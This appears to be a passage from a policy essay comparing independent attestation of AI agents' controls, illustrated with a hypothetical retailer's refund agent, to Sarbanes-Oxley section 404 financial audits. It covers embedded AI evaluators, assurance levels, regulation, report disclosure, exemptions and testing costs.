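| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says the access it has for a six-week pilot is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

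This restriction matters because financial auditors ask staff which errors they have found, and an employee who knows about a missing control is unlikely to mention it if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

Mowshowitz's verdict seems fair. He welcomes the programme, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. He is less convinced by Goodfire's role, which he thinks looks a lot like contract work.

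### What separates these arrangements from an attestation

The closest thing to an attestation so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR checked Anthropic's published claim about a particular risk against private evidence and published its conclusion. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

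An auditor under section 404 has to decide whether the controls are effective. METR could say that crossing the threshold was "plausible", which is probably more honest given the evidence but leaves readers unsure what to do. A required form of opinion would also let customers compare companies.

Attesters also lack agreed criteria. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a strong objection to attesting that a developer will not lose control of its models, but a much weaker one for the refund agent, because the retailer can state its claim in dollars and an attester can check it against a written policy.

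Each assessment has a defined scope that is open to negotiation, but the company makes the final decision. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can still publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A financial auditor has a stronger remedy if its work is restricted, because the law requires its opinion and investors notice when it withholds one, whereas no law requires an opinion from OpenAI's assessors.

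Nobody inspects the assessors either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A UK House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day asking for a confidential copy.

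Byrne has the better argument. The PCAOB's inspectors read auditors' files without publishing the clients' secrets, so confidentiality is a reason to choose the inspector carefully, but not to do without one. A parliamentary committee may not be the ideal reader, but no other body currently does this work.

All these arrangements also concern AI developers, so they might reveal how the model behind the refund agent behaves, but not whether the retailer's supervisors read the requests they approve.

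### How much each level of audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold, after an audit of limited length | Much of the information comes from the company |
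| AAL-2 | Whether claims about risks across the company hold, based on more non-public evidence | The auditor relies less on the company's statements, but still relies on some |
| AAL-3 | Much the same, across more of the company's systems and processes and with fewer assumptions | The company could still be deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters, based on continuous checks | Little, if the methods work |

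The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level of practice as of January 2026. It recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a company that advertised either today would deserve suspicion.

The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain work if companies adopted the scheme. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and labeling weak audits as weak could even hurt some of these organizations.

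The levels were designed with developers in mind, but they are useful for the retailer as well. If the attester tests the monitor using only transaction records that the retailer has selected, a dishonest retailer could leave out the records from bad days. The attester has to trust the retailer much less if it gets payment records directly from the bank and plants its own test cases. These steps take far less work than ruling out every possible deception, which no financial auditor attempts.

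A higher level cannot make up for a poor claim, such as one that leaves out gift cards.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a refund agent could do.

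New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, and it requires much the same disclosures from developers. Neither law requires an outside audit.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but lets developers run the evaluations themselves. Most providers of systems the act classes as high-risk may also assess their own compliance. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

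Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that look for an evaluator and cannot find one. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the checking.

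The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the United States, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Neither these laws nor the code requires an independent opinion on whether a company's controls over its deployed agents work. The SAFE AI draft would place examiners at AI developers, but not at the retailers and hospitals that use their models. For now, US law requires such an opinion only under section 404(b), and that opinion covers an agent only where the agent affects the company's financial statements.

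### Whether enough people can do the work

METR's assessment at Anthropic involved about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one specialist's time. If 2,000 companies each needed an assessment of that size every year, attesters would need about 1,200 specialists, probably far more than the evaluation nonprofits have now.

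But METR was trying to measure how much AI speeds up research at one of the most advanced developers, which is far harder than testing a refund limit. The retailer needs a specialist only to test the monitor and to test whether the agent can be deceived. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise could subcontract or form consortia. Software can also do some of the routine testing.

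Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That should train many people, but the arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the rules for financial auditors, which bar close business relationships with audit clients. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to publish findings that discourage adoption.

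### Whether access creates new risks

Attackers could get into a company's systems through anyone who has access to examine its controls. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody saw sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

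The usual way to protect sensitive material is to keep it at the company. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, and OpenAI gives its assessors a secure environment on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest sometimes showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. They also point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, product testers and prospective buyers.

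These precautions can go too far, because an attester who is allowed to look only at a computer the company has set up may see only what the company has put there. Most of what the retailer's attester needs is less dangerous to share than a developer's trade secrets. The attester can do nearly all its work if it can read the logs, see the permission settings and submit test refunds from accounts it controls. It should not be able to change the agent or send money to anyone else, and the retailer should cancel its access when the work ends.

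### Whether embedded assessors grow too close

People who share an office for months tend to become friends, and they may then hesitate to publish something that could get a friend fired. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says outright that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

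Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Those critics presumably worry that evaluators will be too alarmed, whereas Gyges expects them to be too friendly, and both could be right about different evaluators.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. It also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it had not become too friendly with the company to criticize it. That evidence is weak, though, because this was a single polite disagreement and METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion.

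Financial auditing has rules for this problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner on an audit to hand over to someone else after five years. It also bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods for people moving between AI auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction, and want financial ties disclosed. OpenAI's programme also has rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Outside inspection would help too, because an assessor who went easy on a friend would have to explain the missing tests to an inspector they don't know.

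None of this answers Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Even an unpaid assessor can lose the access its work depends on. A regulator could fix this by making access compulsory. Until one does, large customers could partly fix it through their contracts. A bank buying an agent, for example, could require the vendor to keep its attester for the length of the contract and report any attempt to dismiss it.

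## What the published report should disclose

Even an attester with good access can help customers and patients only through what it and the company publish. The published reports under section 404 are short, and much of what the auditor learns stays private.

### What investors get under section 404

The SEC's rule on control reports, Item 308 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires management to name the framework it used, state whether the controls were effective at year-end, and disclose any material weakness it found. The company must also disclose every quarter any changes that materially affected its controls.

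In its guidance for managers, the SEC (2007) ruled out calling controls effective "except" for a particular weakness. Management also can't leave out a process that it was unable to assess. If a payroll vendor won't let anyone check its controls, management has to decide whether the gap is serious enough to call the company's own controls ineffective.

The auditor's report contains the opinion and a lot of standard wording, so two clean reports may differ in little more than names and dates. An adverse report must also identify the material weakness. If management left the weakness out of its own report, the PCAOB requires the auditor to describe it, along with its actual and potential effects on the accounts.

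For years, investors could easily miss whether an auditor had tested a company's internal controls. In 2013 GAO urged the SEC to consider requiring companies to state this plainly. The SEC replied that investors could work it out from other information, but it later added a check box for it to the cover of the annual report.

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) counted 238 companies with material weaknesses among 3,307 annual reports, or 7%. Companies' descriptions of these weaknesses can be vague. One unnamed company said it lacked "effective controls over certain aspects of the period-end financial reporting process". It then mentioned reconciliations of certain balance sheet accounts, but a reader can't tell which accounts, or whether staff did the reconciliations late, badly or not at all.

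SEC staff sometimes object to vague descriptions of a weakness. Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* reproduces a letter in which they told a company to describe the controls that had failed, because it had said only that the weakness related to its accounting for goodwill and other long-lived assets. The staff want investors to be able to understand what went wrong, how much of the accounts it affects and how the planned repairs would fix it. They also check whether the repair plans suggest a wider problem. If a company reports one bad reconciliation and then retrains its whole finance department, the weakness is probably wider than it said.

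A clear description may even be in the company's interest. Kim and Park (2009), in *Market uncertainty and disclosure of internal control deficiencies*, found that share prices held up better after a company disclosed control problems if uncertainty about the company fell at the same time. They measured uncertainty partly by daily swings in the share price. Reassuring news could both reduce uncertainty and raise the price, but the result held when they adjusted for the two influencing each other.

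### What stays private

Companies' annual control reports need not mention deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. The PCAOB bars auditors from stating in a report that they found no such deficiencies.

Readers can also miss a weakness that a company fixes before year-end, because the annual conclusion covers only the controls at that date. They might find signs of it in the quarterly disclosures of changes, but these are not always reliable. Deloitte's examples include a company that reported no changes to its controls even though they went from ineffective to effective.

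Neither management nor the auditor has to publish a list of the controls tested, the sample sizes or the failure rates. An investor therefore can't tell whether the auditor redid 300 approvals or 20.

### Why reporting a weakness can backfire

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, asked whether companies face consequences for failing to report weaknesses in their internal controls. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to the American Accounting Association's press release about the study, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Another 314 admitted to control weaknesses only once they restated. So of the 448 companies that admitted to a weakness, 30% did so in time to warn investors. An earlier study by Rice and Weber also found that only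 a minority gave a warning.

The companies that had given a warning fared worse after the restatement. Class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely, a change of chief executive or finance chief 15% to 26% more likely, and a change of auditor 6% to 9% more likely. SEC action was about 6% more likely, though the evidence is weaker. These estimates adjust for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. The same pattern appeared in cases with signs of intentional misreporting, where we would most expect silence to bring a penalty.

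*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (UConn School of Business, 2015) argues that a company that has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know. This matters because investors who sue over misreporting have to establish intent. Weber adds that the SEC can also pursue managers more easily if they admitted a problem up front.

Some of the difference may arise because the companies that reported weaknesses had worse ones, in ways that the size of the misstatement doesn't capture. The study also covers only companies that restated, and reporting a weakness may make a restatement less likely because it pushes the company to fix the problem. If reporting raised the chance of a lawsuit after a restatement from 20% to 28% but lowered the chance of a restatement from 10% to 6%, the overall chance of a restatement followed by a lawsuit would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. For a company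 that fixed the weakness without reporting it, that chance would be lower still, at 1.2%.

Hiding a known weakness is still risky. Global Compliance News warns that the SEC would quite likely act against individuals who deliberately hid one. For a manager who cares only about penalties, the study's main lesson is to avoid finding weaknesses. That incentive is bad for any control, but especially for one on an AI agent, because finding a weakness there may require planting test cases.

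### Changing the incentive

A regulator could protect companies that report promptly, for example through a rule that courts may not treat a report made within 30 days of finding a weakness as evidence that managers intended later harm. But a company might report a weakness and then do nothing about it. In 2019 the SEC penalised four companies that had failed to maintain adequate controls for seven to ten consecutive years, even though they had disclosed their weaknesses. The fines ranged from $35,000 to $200,000, according to JD Supra. Cooley PubCo (2019) quotes SEC official Melissa Hodgman as saying that disclosure "is not enough without meaningful remediation". Any protection should therefore end if the company misses its published repair date, and it should never reduce what the company owes to people its agent has harmed.

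Penalties for unsupported claims of effectiveness would apply to managers who avoid looking for weaknesses. The penalties should depend on whether the company had evidence for its claim, because even a careful company can be wrong. Item 308 already requires companies to keep such evidence. But the penalties have to be large enough for companies to notice. The SEC (2016) announced that Magnum Hunter, which had wrongly told investors that its controls were effective, agreed to pay $250,000, subject to approval by a bankruptcy court. Its former finance chief agreed to pay $25,000 and its consultant $15,000, while its former chief accounting officer and its audit partner accepted suspensions and can apply for reinstatement after a year. The company's penalty was only $50,000 more than the largest fine for the four companies that had told investors about their weaknesses.

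In financial reporting, chief executives and finance chiefs must already personally certify their companies' periodic reports. Management must also confirm to the auditor in writing that it has disclosed every deficiency it identified and that it did not base its own conclusion on the auditor's tests. If it refuses, the auditor can't give an opinion. But executives were certifying reports throughout the period that Rice and colleagues studied, and most of those companies still gave no warning. Certification would probably do more for AI agents if executives had to confirm specific facts, such as that staff had compared the list of agents with the company's payments to AI vendors, because that is harder to sign without checking than a general statement that the controls are sound.

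Penalties for unsupported claims seem the most useful of these remedies, because protecting honest reports achieves little if nobody looks for weaknesses. Limited protection for prompt reporting would complement the penalties by making it less risky to look.

### What a report on AI agents should contain

Current reports on AI developers are a poor model, since Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of outside audits was inconsistent and often gave little detail about methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators who work inside AI developers to publish detailed reports covering the scope, findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. Most of these disclosures would also suit a report on the retailer.

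The table below shows what a report on the refund agent might contain. The test results come from the earlier examples, and the other details are invented.

| Item | What the retailer's report might say | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and versions | Covers the refund agent and all five models it used in 2027, but not the warehouse agent | They may otherwise assume that the opinion covers every agent |
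| Harm and threshold | Less than $1 million a year in refunds that the written policy did not allow | "Effective" has no clear meaning without a limit |
| Controls tested | The $500 limit by each route, staff approval, the monitor, and sign-off for model changes | They can notice a missing control, such as one on gift cards |
| Number of tests | 60 approvals decided afresh and 50 planted refunds | A clean result from a few tests is weak evidence |
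| Failures, with intervals | No wrong approvals, so a failure rate of up to 4.9%; 5 planted refunds missed, so a miss rate of 4% to 21% | The interval shows how bad the control could be |
| Overrides | Staff switched off the monitor once, for six hours | A control stops nothing while it is off |
| Incidents | Two, costing $31,000; a customer reported one and staff found the other | How people found an incident shows whether detection works |
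| Changes since testing | A new model on 10 February 2028, not yet tested | The results may describe an agent that is no longer in use |
| Reliance on vendors | The model developer's controls over updates, for which the retailer has no evidence | A failure at the vendor could defeat the retailer's controls |
| Repairs | Software now blocks unapproved model changes, and the attester has tested it | They can tell a working repair from a promise |
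| Redactions, by subject | One page on how the monitor selects refunds | They can judge what kind of information is missing |

Companies will probably resist publishing their failures more than anything else, because a company that tests more will find more of them. Reporting confidence intervals for failure rates makes the comparison fairer. A company with 3 failures in 300 tests looks worse than one with none in 20, but its true failure rate is unlikely to be above 3%, while the other company's could be as high as 14%.

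A miss rate can also be low because the attester planted easy cases, so the report should state what kinds of case the attester used and how many of each. Alongside the incident count, the retailer should publish the share of refunds in the bank's records that also appear in the agent's log. If the log is missing 600 refunds a month, a count of two incidents may be too low.

The entry on overrides lets readers estimate how much the agent refunded while the monitor was off. At 55 refunds an hour, the agent would have paid about 330 refunds in those six hours, worth roughly $50,000. That is far too little to undermine the claim, but if the monitor had been off for a month, readers would want to know why the attester still relied on it.

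Financial auditors already ask about changes between year-end and the date of their report. If they learn of something in that period that materially harms the controls as of year-end, they should give an adverse opinion. But they must decline to give an opinion on repairs that management says it made after year-end. A company that wants an opinion on a repair can hire its auditor under PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a voluntary standard for reporting on whether a particular material weakness still exists on a date that management chooses. The same option would be useful for agents, so that a retailer that fixes its monitor in February does not have to wait a year for anyone to confirm the fix.

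If the retailer had to treat vendors under the SEC's rule for processes it can't assess, it might have to call its controls ineffective whenever a model developer refused to provide evidence. That would be too strict if the retailer's own monitor could catch a bad update. The attester should give the developer's controls no credit and decide whether the retailer's controls are good enough on their own.

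The first page of the report should also state whether an independent attester tested the controls or only management assessed them. Readers of AI companies' announcements could easily confuse the two.

### Two descriptions of the same weakness

The refund agent's material weakness is the model change that went live without a manager's sign-off. A useful disclosure might read:

> The retailer's controls over its refund agent were not effective in 2027. On 6 July, staff replaced the agent's model without a manager's required approval, and nobody else checked the new model. Managers approved the year's three other changes. A faulty model could have paid $1.44 million in wrongful refunds, above the $1 million threshold, if such refunds rose to 8% of the total and staff took three months to notice. This estimate assumes the monitor would not have reduced the loss, which the attester had tested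 only with the old model. The attester found no breach of the policy in 300 refunds paid after the change. Since 15 November, software has blocked model changes that no manager has approved. In December the attester submitted two unapproved changes to a test copy, and the software blocked both. The attester will test the monitor with the new model by 31 January 2028.

A vague version, in the style of many financial reports, might read:

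> The company identified a material weakness in some change management controls over its AI systems. Management takes this matter seriously and is improving its processes.

The vague version is accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it which agent was involved, whether staff had skipped one approval or all four, or whether the possible loss was $1.44 million or $144 million. Nor could the reader tell whether the retailer had installed software to block unapproved changes or only sent its staff a memo. Because the company never described the failure, nobody outside it could check next year whether the repair had addressed the problem.

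The longer version also lets readers disagree with the attester, for example by redoing the estimate assuming that staff would notice a bad model within a month. The 300 clean refunds suggest that probably fewer than 1% of refunds after the change were wrongful. That should reassure customers about what happened, although it doesn't remove the weakness.

### What to keep from attackers

Publishing the retailer's miss rates for each kind of refund would help honest readers, but it would also show dishonest customers what to try. AI developers also worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

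Most of the items in the table, such as the loss threshold and the number of approvals the attester redid, are of little use to an attacker. But it could help an attacker to know which bad actions the monitor tends to miss, what rules it applies and who can switch it off. The retailer can reasonably withhold these details until it has fixed the problem, but there should be a deadline, because otherwise it could keep a weakness secret by not repairing it. Security researchers often give a software vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details.

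Secrecy also protects some systems less than others. Anyone can ask the retailer for a refund, so a fraudster can easily find the monitor's weak spots by submitting a few dozen requests. A hospital's agent may be much harder to probe from outside, so a published description could substantially help an attacker.

The main choice is between publishing the full report and publishing a summary with a confidential annex:

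| | Full public report | Public summary and confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check the evidence | Anyone | Only those allowed to read the annex |
| Help for attackers | More, unless the attester removes sensitive details | Less, if the annex stays secure |
| Effect on the attester's writing | Pressure to be bland | More freedom to be specific, at least in the annex |
| Main way to abuse it | Heavy redaction | Moving embarrassing findings into the annex |

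Vendors can already share a SOC 2 report with customers in confidence and publish a shorter SOC 3 report for everyone else. But a SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests and results, which a reader would need to judge the auditor's opinion.

For agents, a summary and annex seems the better choice, provided the company isn't free to decide what goes in each. The public part should include every item in the table and every material weakness, along with any finding that would merely embarrass the company. The annex should contain only details that would help someone exploit a weakness or would reveal a genuine trade secret or personal data.

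Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. The retailer's attester could write, "The retailer removed one page on how the monitor selects refunds. This does not affect our opinion." If the missing page did affect the opinion, the attester would say so, and readers would know to trust the public version less. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress, which would make it harder to leave a problem in the annex and forget about it.

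Someone independent still has to read the annex. A regulator and whoever inspects the attester should always have access, and a large business customer could get it by signing a confidentiality agreement. Individual patients can't realistically do that, so someone with a duty to act for them has to read a hospital's annex.

The annex may not stay confidential in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to share incident reports and unredacted reports, because sharing these documents can expose them to compelled disclosure. A company that fears this might press its attester to put less in writing. Protection for prompt reporting would reduce that fear, but it should not let a company use the annex to keep evidence from someone its agent has harmed.

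## Who should be covered, how often and at what cost

For some companies, the cost of testing an agent's controls and publishing the results would exceed any benefit. Section 404(b) raised the same problem for financial controls, and Congress and the SEC responded by exempting one group of companies after another, based on size, age or revenue.

### Three rounds of exemptions

The SEC had repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million before Congress exempted them in 2010.

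In 2012 Congress exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years after they first sell shares to the public. The annual revenue limit is now $1.235 billion, so some of these companies are not small. The 2020 exemption covered companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. GAO gives the example of biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything.

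### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring attestation only from companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row and have filed public reports for at least five years. The SEC estimates that this would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those now covered. The 1,146 companies still covered would account for about 93.5% of the total public float.

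The proposal was still awaiting approval on 21 September, when Umesh (2026) reported on it in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since.

The main argument for the proposal is that the cost of being public keeps companies off the stock market. The number of companies filing domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that when companies stay private, ordinary investors can't share in their growth. Exempt companies would keep their other checks and could still buy an attestation.

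These are reasonable points, but the link between compliance costs and stock market listings is weak. The SEC itself says these costs are only one of several factors in the decision to go public. In a July 2026 comment letter, Georgiev cites research that attributes the decline in small listings mainly to other causes, such as the preferences of large investors.

Georgiev's most persuasive objection concerns large companies that have recently separated from a parent. GE Vernova, formerly part of General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. Its auditor must already attest to its controls. The proposal would remove that requirement until GE Vernova had filed its own reports for five years, as if it were a start-up. Georgiev suggests letting the largest companies keep their current status when the rules change, and setting a much shorter waiting period for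 large companies that separate in future.

Judging by the SEC's figures, this would cost little. Without the five-year rule, 1,234 companies would remain covered, only 88 more than under the proposal. Even if an attestation cost GE Vernova $1 million a year, that would be less than 0.003% of its revenue.

Georgiev also objects to using the 93.5% figure to justify the proposal. The figure may reassure someone who owns a small stake in every company, but a person with most of their savings in one mid-sized company gains nothing from audits of larger ones.

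Others object to the five-year rule too. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), which supports the aim of cutting compliance costs, points out that very large AI companies may soon go public and would be exempt for five years. The existing five-year exemption has a revenue limit, so experience with it provides little evidence about companies of that size. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) also opposes exempting companies of any size for five years, though the audit firms the Center represents would lose fees under such an exemption.

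Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2026) describes opposition from 49 investors, unions and public interest groups. The investor group PRI argues that attestation matters most for the mid-sized companies that would lose it. This claim is harder to judge because the study of the 2020 exemption found no decline in the quality of accounts but covered only low-revenue companies.

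### What an attestation costs

GAO examined audit fees at 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. In the year companies became subject to section 404(b), their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then generally levelled off. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies. Companies also tend to become covered because they have grown, and larger companies pay more for audits anyway.

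In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year. GAO's figure is close, but it covers only audit fees. The SEC also cites a 2017 estimate that attestation adds about $100,000 a year to audit fees.

The companies the SEC now wants to exempt are larger than most of those in the earlier research, so they probably pay more. Umesh, citing the Financial Times, says accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, which is about $250,000 for each newly exempt company.

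The burden depends heavily on company size. A $210,000 cost is 2.1% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but about 0.01% for one with $2 billion. This is the best argument for exempting small companies, and it weakens quickly as companies grow.

The SEC estimates that its whole proposal, which also reduces other disclosures, would save companies about $1.87 billion a year and impose costs of $73,960. The cost figure is so small because it counts only new compliance work. The SEC discusses the possible harm to investors from weaker controls but does not estimate it in dollars, so the two totals aren't enough to judge whether the exemption is worthwhile.

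### Why so few companies volunteer

Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to obtain an attestation in 2024, and the share was never much higher between 2005 and 2011.

A company can sensibly decline to buy an attestation even if its total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose an attestation costs $210,000 and prevents expected losses of $150,000 to the company and $200,000 to its employees, customers and suppliers. The total benefit is $350,000, but the company itself would lose $60,000 by buying one.

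Some of these outside benefits come from preventing fraud. Taylor, Schroeder and colleagues (2019), in *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Filer Definitions*, argue that even one or two additional frauds would hurt employees, retirees, customers and suppliers as well as investors. The SEC also concedes that managers may overlook benefits to the wider market, such as greater confidence among investors.

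Investors seem to care about the information. Before the 2020 exemption, an SEC commissioner's *Statement on Proposed Amendments to Sarbanes Oxley 404(b) Accelerated Filer Definition* presented data showing that share prices reacted most to material weaknesses at the companies about to become exempt. This doesn't prove that the attestations were worth their cost, and the commissioner acknowledged that the result has several possible explanations.

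Low uptake is still some evidence that the benefit to companies is modest. If investors would pay much more for shares in companies with an attestation, more managers would presumably buy one. For AI agents, voluntary uptake would be an even poorer guide to the total benefit, because more of the harm can fall on people outside the company.

### Which agents to cover

A scheme for agents could decide who needs an attestation in three main ways:

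| Basis for coverage | Main advantage | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Easy to check from the accounts | Small companies with dangerous agents | Run the agent through a small subsidiary |
| Number of agents | Reflects how widely the company uses them | A single agent with wide powers | Combine several agents into one |
| Possible harm | Directs the testing to where it matters most | Harms that nobody foresaw | Understate what the agent can do |

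Size is a sensible basis for deciding which companies to cover in financial reporting, because shareholders can't normally lose more than their shares are worth. Public float therefore roughly limits the direct harm that false accounts can do to them. There is no such limit for an agent, which can do far more damage than its owner could pay for.

A rule based on company size or number of agents could exempt companies whose agents can do serious harm. Suppose a private company with 12 employees and $3 million in revenue runs one agent, which decides where to send ambulances in a county of 200,000 people. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue runs 400 agents that draft product descriptions, which staff check before publishing. The rule would cover the retailer, whose agents' mistakes are a nuisance, and exempt the ambulance company, even though someone could die if its agent sent an ambulance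 to the wrong address.

Agents may also make a company's size a worse guide over time. The ambulance company can be so small partly because its agent does work that once needed a room full of dispatchers.

Cost is still a problem for a company like this. Attestations on agents have no long price history, but one that cost $210,000 would take 7% of the company's revenue. The company should still be covered, but the attester could test only the controls on dispatch. If the company served ten counties, they could split the cost of one report, at $21,000 each.

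Possible harm is therefore the best basis for coverage, although it is the hardest to apply. A regulator could ask whether an agent could injure someone, take an action that staff can't undo, expose sensitive records, or cost outsiders a lot of money before anyone stopped it. The answers should be based on the agent's actual permissions, not its record so far.

By this test, the retailer probably shouldn't be required to get an attestation for its refund agent. It would bear most of the losses, so it already has good reason to check its controls. It might still buy one to satisfy its lenders or insurers.

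Any threshold will tempt companies to stay just below it, as the SEC warns about its $2 billion limit. If attestation applied to agents that can move at least $1 million of customers' money a day, a company could replace one such agent with four that can each move $300,000. The rule should therefore add together the amounts that agents can move if they do the same job or share controls.

Two features of the SEC's proposal would work badly for agents. First, a company would be covered only after two years above the threshold, which avoids sudden changes in status when share prices jump. But a company can give an agent new powers in an afternoon, so the attester should test a high-consequence agent before it starts work. Second, every new public company would get five years to adjust. People know least about new agents, so restricting what they can do at first would be safer than postponing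 the checks.

### How often to test

An attester can give an opinion on the controls at one date each year, give an opinion on a whole period, or repeat some tests after each major change:

| Timing | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly opinion as of one date | Lowest, with one main round of testing | Failures that the company fixed before that date |
| Opinion covering a period | Higher, with tests spread over the year | Readers may learn of a failure more than a year later |
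| New tests after each major change | Depends on how often the company makes changes | Unreported changes, and controls that get worse without one |

The faster agents change, the more a yearly opinion misses. The retailer used five models in 2027. If it used each for the same length of time, an attester who tested only the one in use at year-end would have no evidence of how the controls performed with the other four, which would have handled about $58 million of the year's $72 million in refunds.

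A period opinion solves this but arrives late. If a control failed in January 2027 and the attester published its opinion in March 2028, customers would wait 14 months to hear about it. That delay is too long for an agent that dispatches ambulances, though it may be tolerable for one that handles refunds.

Testing after each change gives the quickest warning, but it misses model updates that nobody reports and can miss problems that develop without a change. For example, dishonest customers may gradually learn which requests the monitor misses, even if the retailer changes nothing.

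Frequent retesting can become expensive. Suppose a full round of tests costs $100,000 and a limited retest with planted cases costs $10,000. Running the limited retest after each model change would add $40,000 a year for four changes, but $520,000 for weekly changes. To avoid that expense, a company might put off useful updates, including security fixes. It should be able to install an urgent fix immediately, provided it tests the fix within a few days and limits what the agent can do until then.

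For agents that can do serious harm, the best arrangement is probably a period opinion plus a limited retest after every major change. These would include a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a higher spending limit, but not a corrected spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. The attester should also run planted cases at unannounced times to help catch unreported changes and gradual decline. For less dangerous agents, a yearly opinion is much better than nothing.

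### Starting in phases

The first standard for Section 404 audits was expensive to comply with, and the PCAOB replaced it three years later. SEC staff found that audit fees rose steeply at first and that compliance costs fell after the change. The first standard for AI agents will probably have similar problems, so it should apply to only a small number of companies at first.

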